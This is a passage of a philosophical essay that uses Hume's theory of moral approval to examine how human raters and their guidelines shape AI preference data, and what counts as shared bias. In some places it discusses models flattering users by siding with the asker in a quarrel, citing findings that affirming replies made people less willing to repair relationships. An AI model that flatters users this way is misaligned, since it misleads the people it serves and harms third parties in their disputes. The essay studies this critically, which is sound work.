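Suppose a company's guidelines tell raters to prefer the answer that puts some blame on the user whenever the user has neglected a shared task. Eleven raters follow the guidelines and all choose that answer. Their choice may well be right, but they could have made it without considering the colleague.

Coyne would say that these raters extend the developers' judgment. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, and Coyne reports that agreement below 75% counted against applicants. Developers who want only an extension of their own views can overrule a contractor whenever they disagree. They couldn't overrule Hume's judges on the intersubjective reading, because the judges' agreement is the standard.

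In the *Treatise*, Hume responds to philosophers who claimed that politicians invented moral distinctions by teaching people to feel honour and shame. He doesn't deny that teaching can influence moral feelings, but he argues that this teaching could only have worked if people already felt approval and blame. Otherwise they wouldn't have understood words such as "laudable" and "odious". By the same reasoning, someone who writes guidelines for raters can direct their approval but can't create it with a definition, and raters who merely look up the required verdict contribute no approval of their own.

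Hume's own work contains a good reply to this, since he accepts impartial language from people whose feelings don't change. A rater who still sympathises with the user but chooses the critical answer has done what Hume expects of a fair speaker. On Chamberlain's reading of the *Enquiry*, the rater has to do even less, which is to leave the warmer feelings unspoken. Neither account requires the rater's feelings to change, so it can't be an objection to guidelines that raters don't feel the impartiality they express.

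The rater's reason for choosing those words matters more. Hume's master calls Brutus more admirable than his servant because he knows how he would feel if he were as close to Brutus as he is to his servant. An obedient rater chooses the critical answer because the guidelines require it. If the company reversed the guidelines, the obedient rater would reverse the verdict, while the master would go on admiring Brutus. This can happen in practice, since OpenAI changed the order of its priorities between collecting training data and evaluating the finished model.

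A developer could test for the difference by giving some raters both sides of the quarrel and no rule about blame. If they also choose the critical answer, the guidelines probably led the other raters to a verdict they could have reached themselves. If the agreement disappears, it probably came from whoever wrote the guidelines. The test isn't perfect, because raters without guidelines may make different mistakes.

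Agreement among raters is much closer to what Hume meant when the instruction gives them a standpoint and leaves the verdict to them ("Read the colleague's account and imagine having to work with both people") than when it dictates the verdict ("Choose the answer that blames the user"). Even a standpoint can favour one side, though, if its author leaves out someone the email hurt.

Defenders of detailed guidelines could point out that people also learn ordinary moral words by conforming to other speakers. Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, says that language guides people almost infallibly in sorting good qualities from bad. He thinks a philosopher can list the virtues just by asking of each quality whether he would like people to attribute it to him, and whether a friend or an enemy would do so. But many speakers with different interests shaped this moral vocabulary,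 and no single author can revise it overnight. Guidelines would be more like this vocabulary if people on different sides of such quarrels wrote them together. Coyne describes a variant of Constitutional AI in which an outside body, chosen for example because it represents the public, writes the principles. The AI judge then extends that body's views instead of the developer's.

### When everyone shares the mistake

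A statistician counts a leaning shared by all raters as a bias if it makes their ratings differ from the answer's true quality. Hume has no truth outside human feeling to compare a shared leaning with, so if everyone approved of flattery, he might seem forced to call it a virtue.

He avoids this because approval can rest on a false belief. People naturally praise giving money to beggars, he says, because it seems to relieve distress, but they come to see it as a weakness when they notice that it encourages idleness. The ancients praised the killing of tyrants until experience showed that it made rulers more suspicious and cruel. Opinions of luxury changed in the opposite direction. Hume says that people "universally regarded" it as a vice while they believed that it corrupted governments, but that writers who argue that it encourages industry and the arts lead them to see it as innocent or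 even praiseworthy. So for Hume, even a unanimous judgment can be mistaken. He may be wrong that giving to beggars encourages idleness, but if so, his own method would restore the praise.

This gives shared bias a meaning that doesn't depend on a truth outside the raters:

shared bias = present approval − corrected approval

In the earlier example, raters prefer the supportive answer by 0.2. Suppose they would prefer the critical answer by 0.3 if they knew the relevant facts and considered everyone involved. If we count preference for the supportive answer as positive, the bias is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5, the same as before. The arithmetic of averaging doesn't change either, but the true quality q is now what the raters themselves would approve of after correction.

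Hume's most famous attack on a widely admired way of life is harder to fit into this scheme. In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, he lists the "monkish virtues", which include celibacy, fasting, penance, humility, silence and solitude. He says that men of sense everywhere reject them because they make nobody richer, more useful to society, better company or more able to enjoy life. He adds that they dull the mind and harden the heart, so he counts them as vices. He blames superstition and false religion for their good reputation.

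If people admire fasting because they believe it secures a place in heaven, Hume can treat them like the people who praised alms and say that their approval depends on a false belief about consequences. But a monk might accept everything Hume says about the worldly effects of fasting and still admire it without expecting a reward. It is then much less clear what the monk's mistake is. Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, questions whether Hume's rejection of these qualities is fully consistent with his philosophy. *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"* objects that monks are human too, and that a standpoint that excludes them is no longer general.

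*What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?* argues that Hume ultimately lets consensus decide disputed cases, and that usefulness is relevant because it influences what people approve of. This reading is more favourable to pooling than the others, but it depends heavily on which people are chosen. Hume appeals to men of sense, and if part of having sense is rejecting fasting, their agreement proves nothing. *The Algorithmic Eye* finds a similar circle in Hume's theory of taste, where good critics are those who recognise good works and good works are those that good critics recognise. Hume can escape it only if people can identify good judges without looking at their verdicts. A developer who removes every rater who likes flattery, and then reports that the rest dislike it, makes the same mistake. Removing raters who didn't read the user's message is fairer, because that fault doesn't depend on which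 answer they chose.

### What an informed spectator would need to know

Flattery is a lot like giving money to beggars in Hume's example. It relieves distress at once, and Hume counts being agreeable as a merit, so the user's pleasure in the supportive answer counts in its favour. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received affirming replies became less willing to repair their relationships. A spectator who knew this would have reason to approve of such replies less.

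Other facts could change the spectator's view of the quarrel itself. The table gives some possibilities.

| What the spectator learns | Approval of the supportive answer |
|---|---|
| The colleague sent reminders before both meetings | Falls, because the user had a fair chance to take part |
| The colleague moved both meetings without telling the user | Rises, because the user did not neglect the work |
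| The colleague has often left other people's names off joint work | Rises, because the omission looks like a lasting trait |
| A manager ended the presentation before the colleague could give credit | Falls, because the colleague did not steal the credit |
| The user is a friend of the spectator | Should stay the same |

The model had no way to get most of these facts when it answered. It would be unfair to call an answer bad because of a reminder the user never mentioned, or good because the user turned out to be blameless. Hume's treatment of luck helps because he judges a trait by its usual effects. Training also turns single choices into a general tendency, so raters can ask what usually happens when a model accepts the asker's story without question. They would then consider everyone who brings the model a quarrel and everyone on the other side. A habit of agreeing with whoever asks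 will support some people who are right, but also many who are wrong.

Knowing the facts may not be enough if raters aren't thinking about them. Hume says that most people admire military glory, while calmer people remember the ruined provinces and sacked cities. While they picture the damage, they are more inclined to hate the hero's ambition than to admire it. But when they look at the hero himself, they can't help admiring him again. Similarly, a rater may know that the email humiliated the colleague but forget this while reading a warm, well-written reply. Showing the colleague's account next to the two answers would probably work better than mentioning it in training a month earlier.

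After all this, raters might still prefer the gentler answer, since a preference for kindness over candour might survive full knowledge of what each does to the user, the colleague and their team. A statistician could still suppose that these informed and impartial raters were all wrong about the answer's true quality, but Hume would have no reason to think so. By contrast, if raters like confident wording because they think it signals accuracy, their approval should fall when they see the errors it helped them miss.
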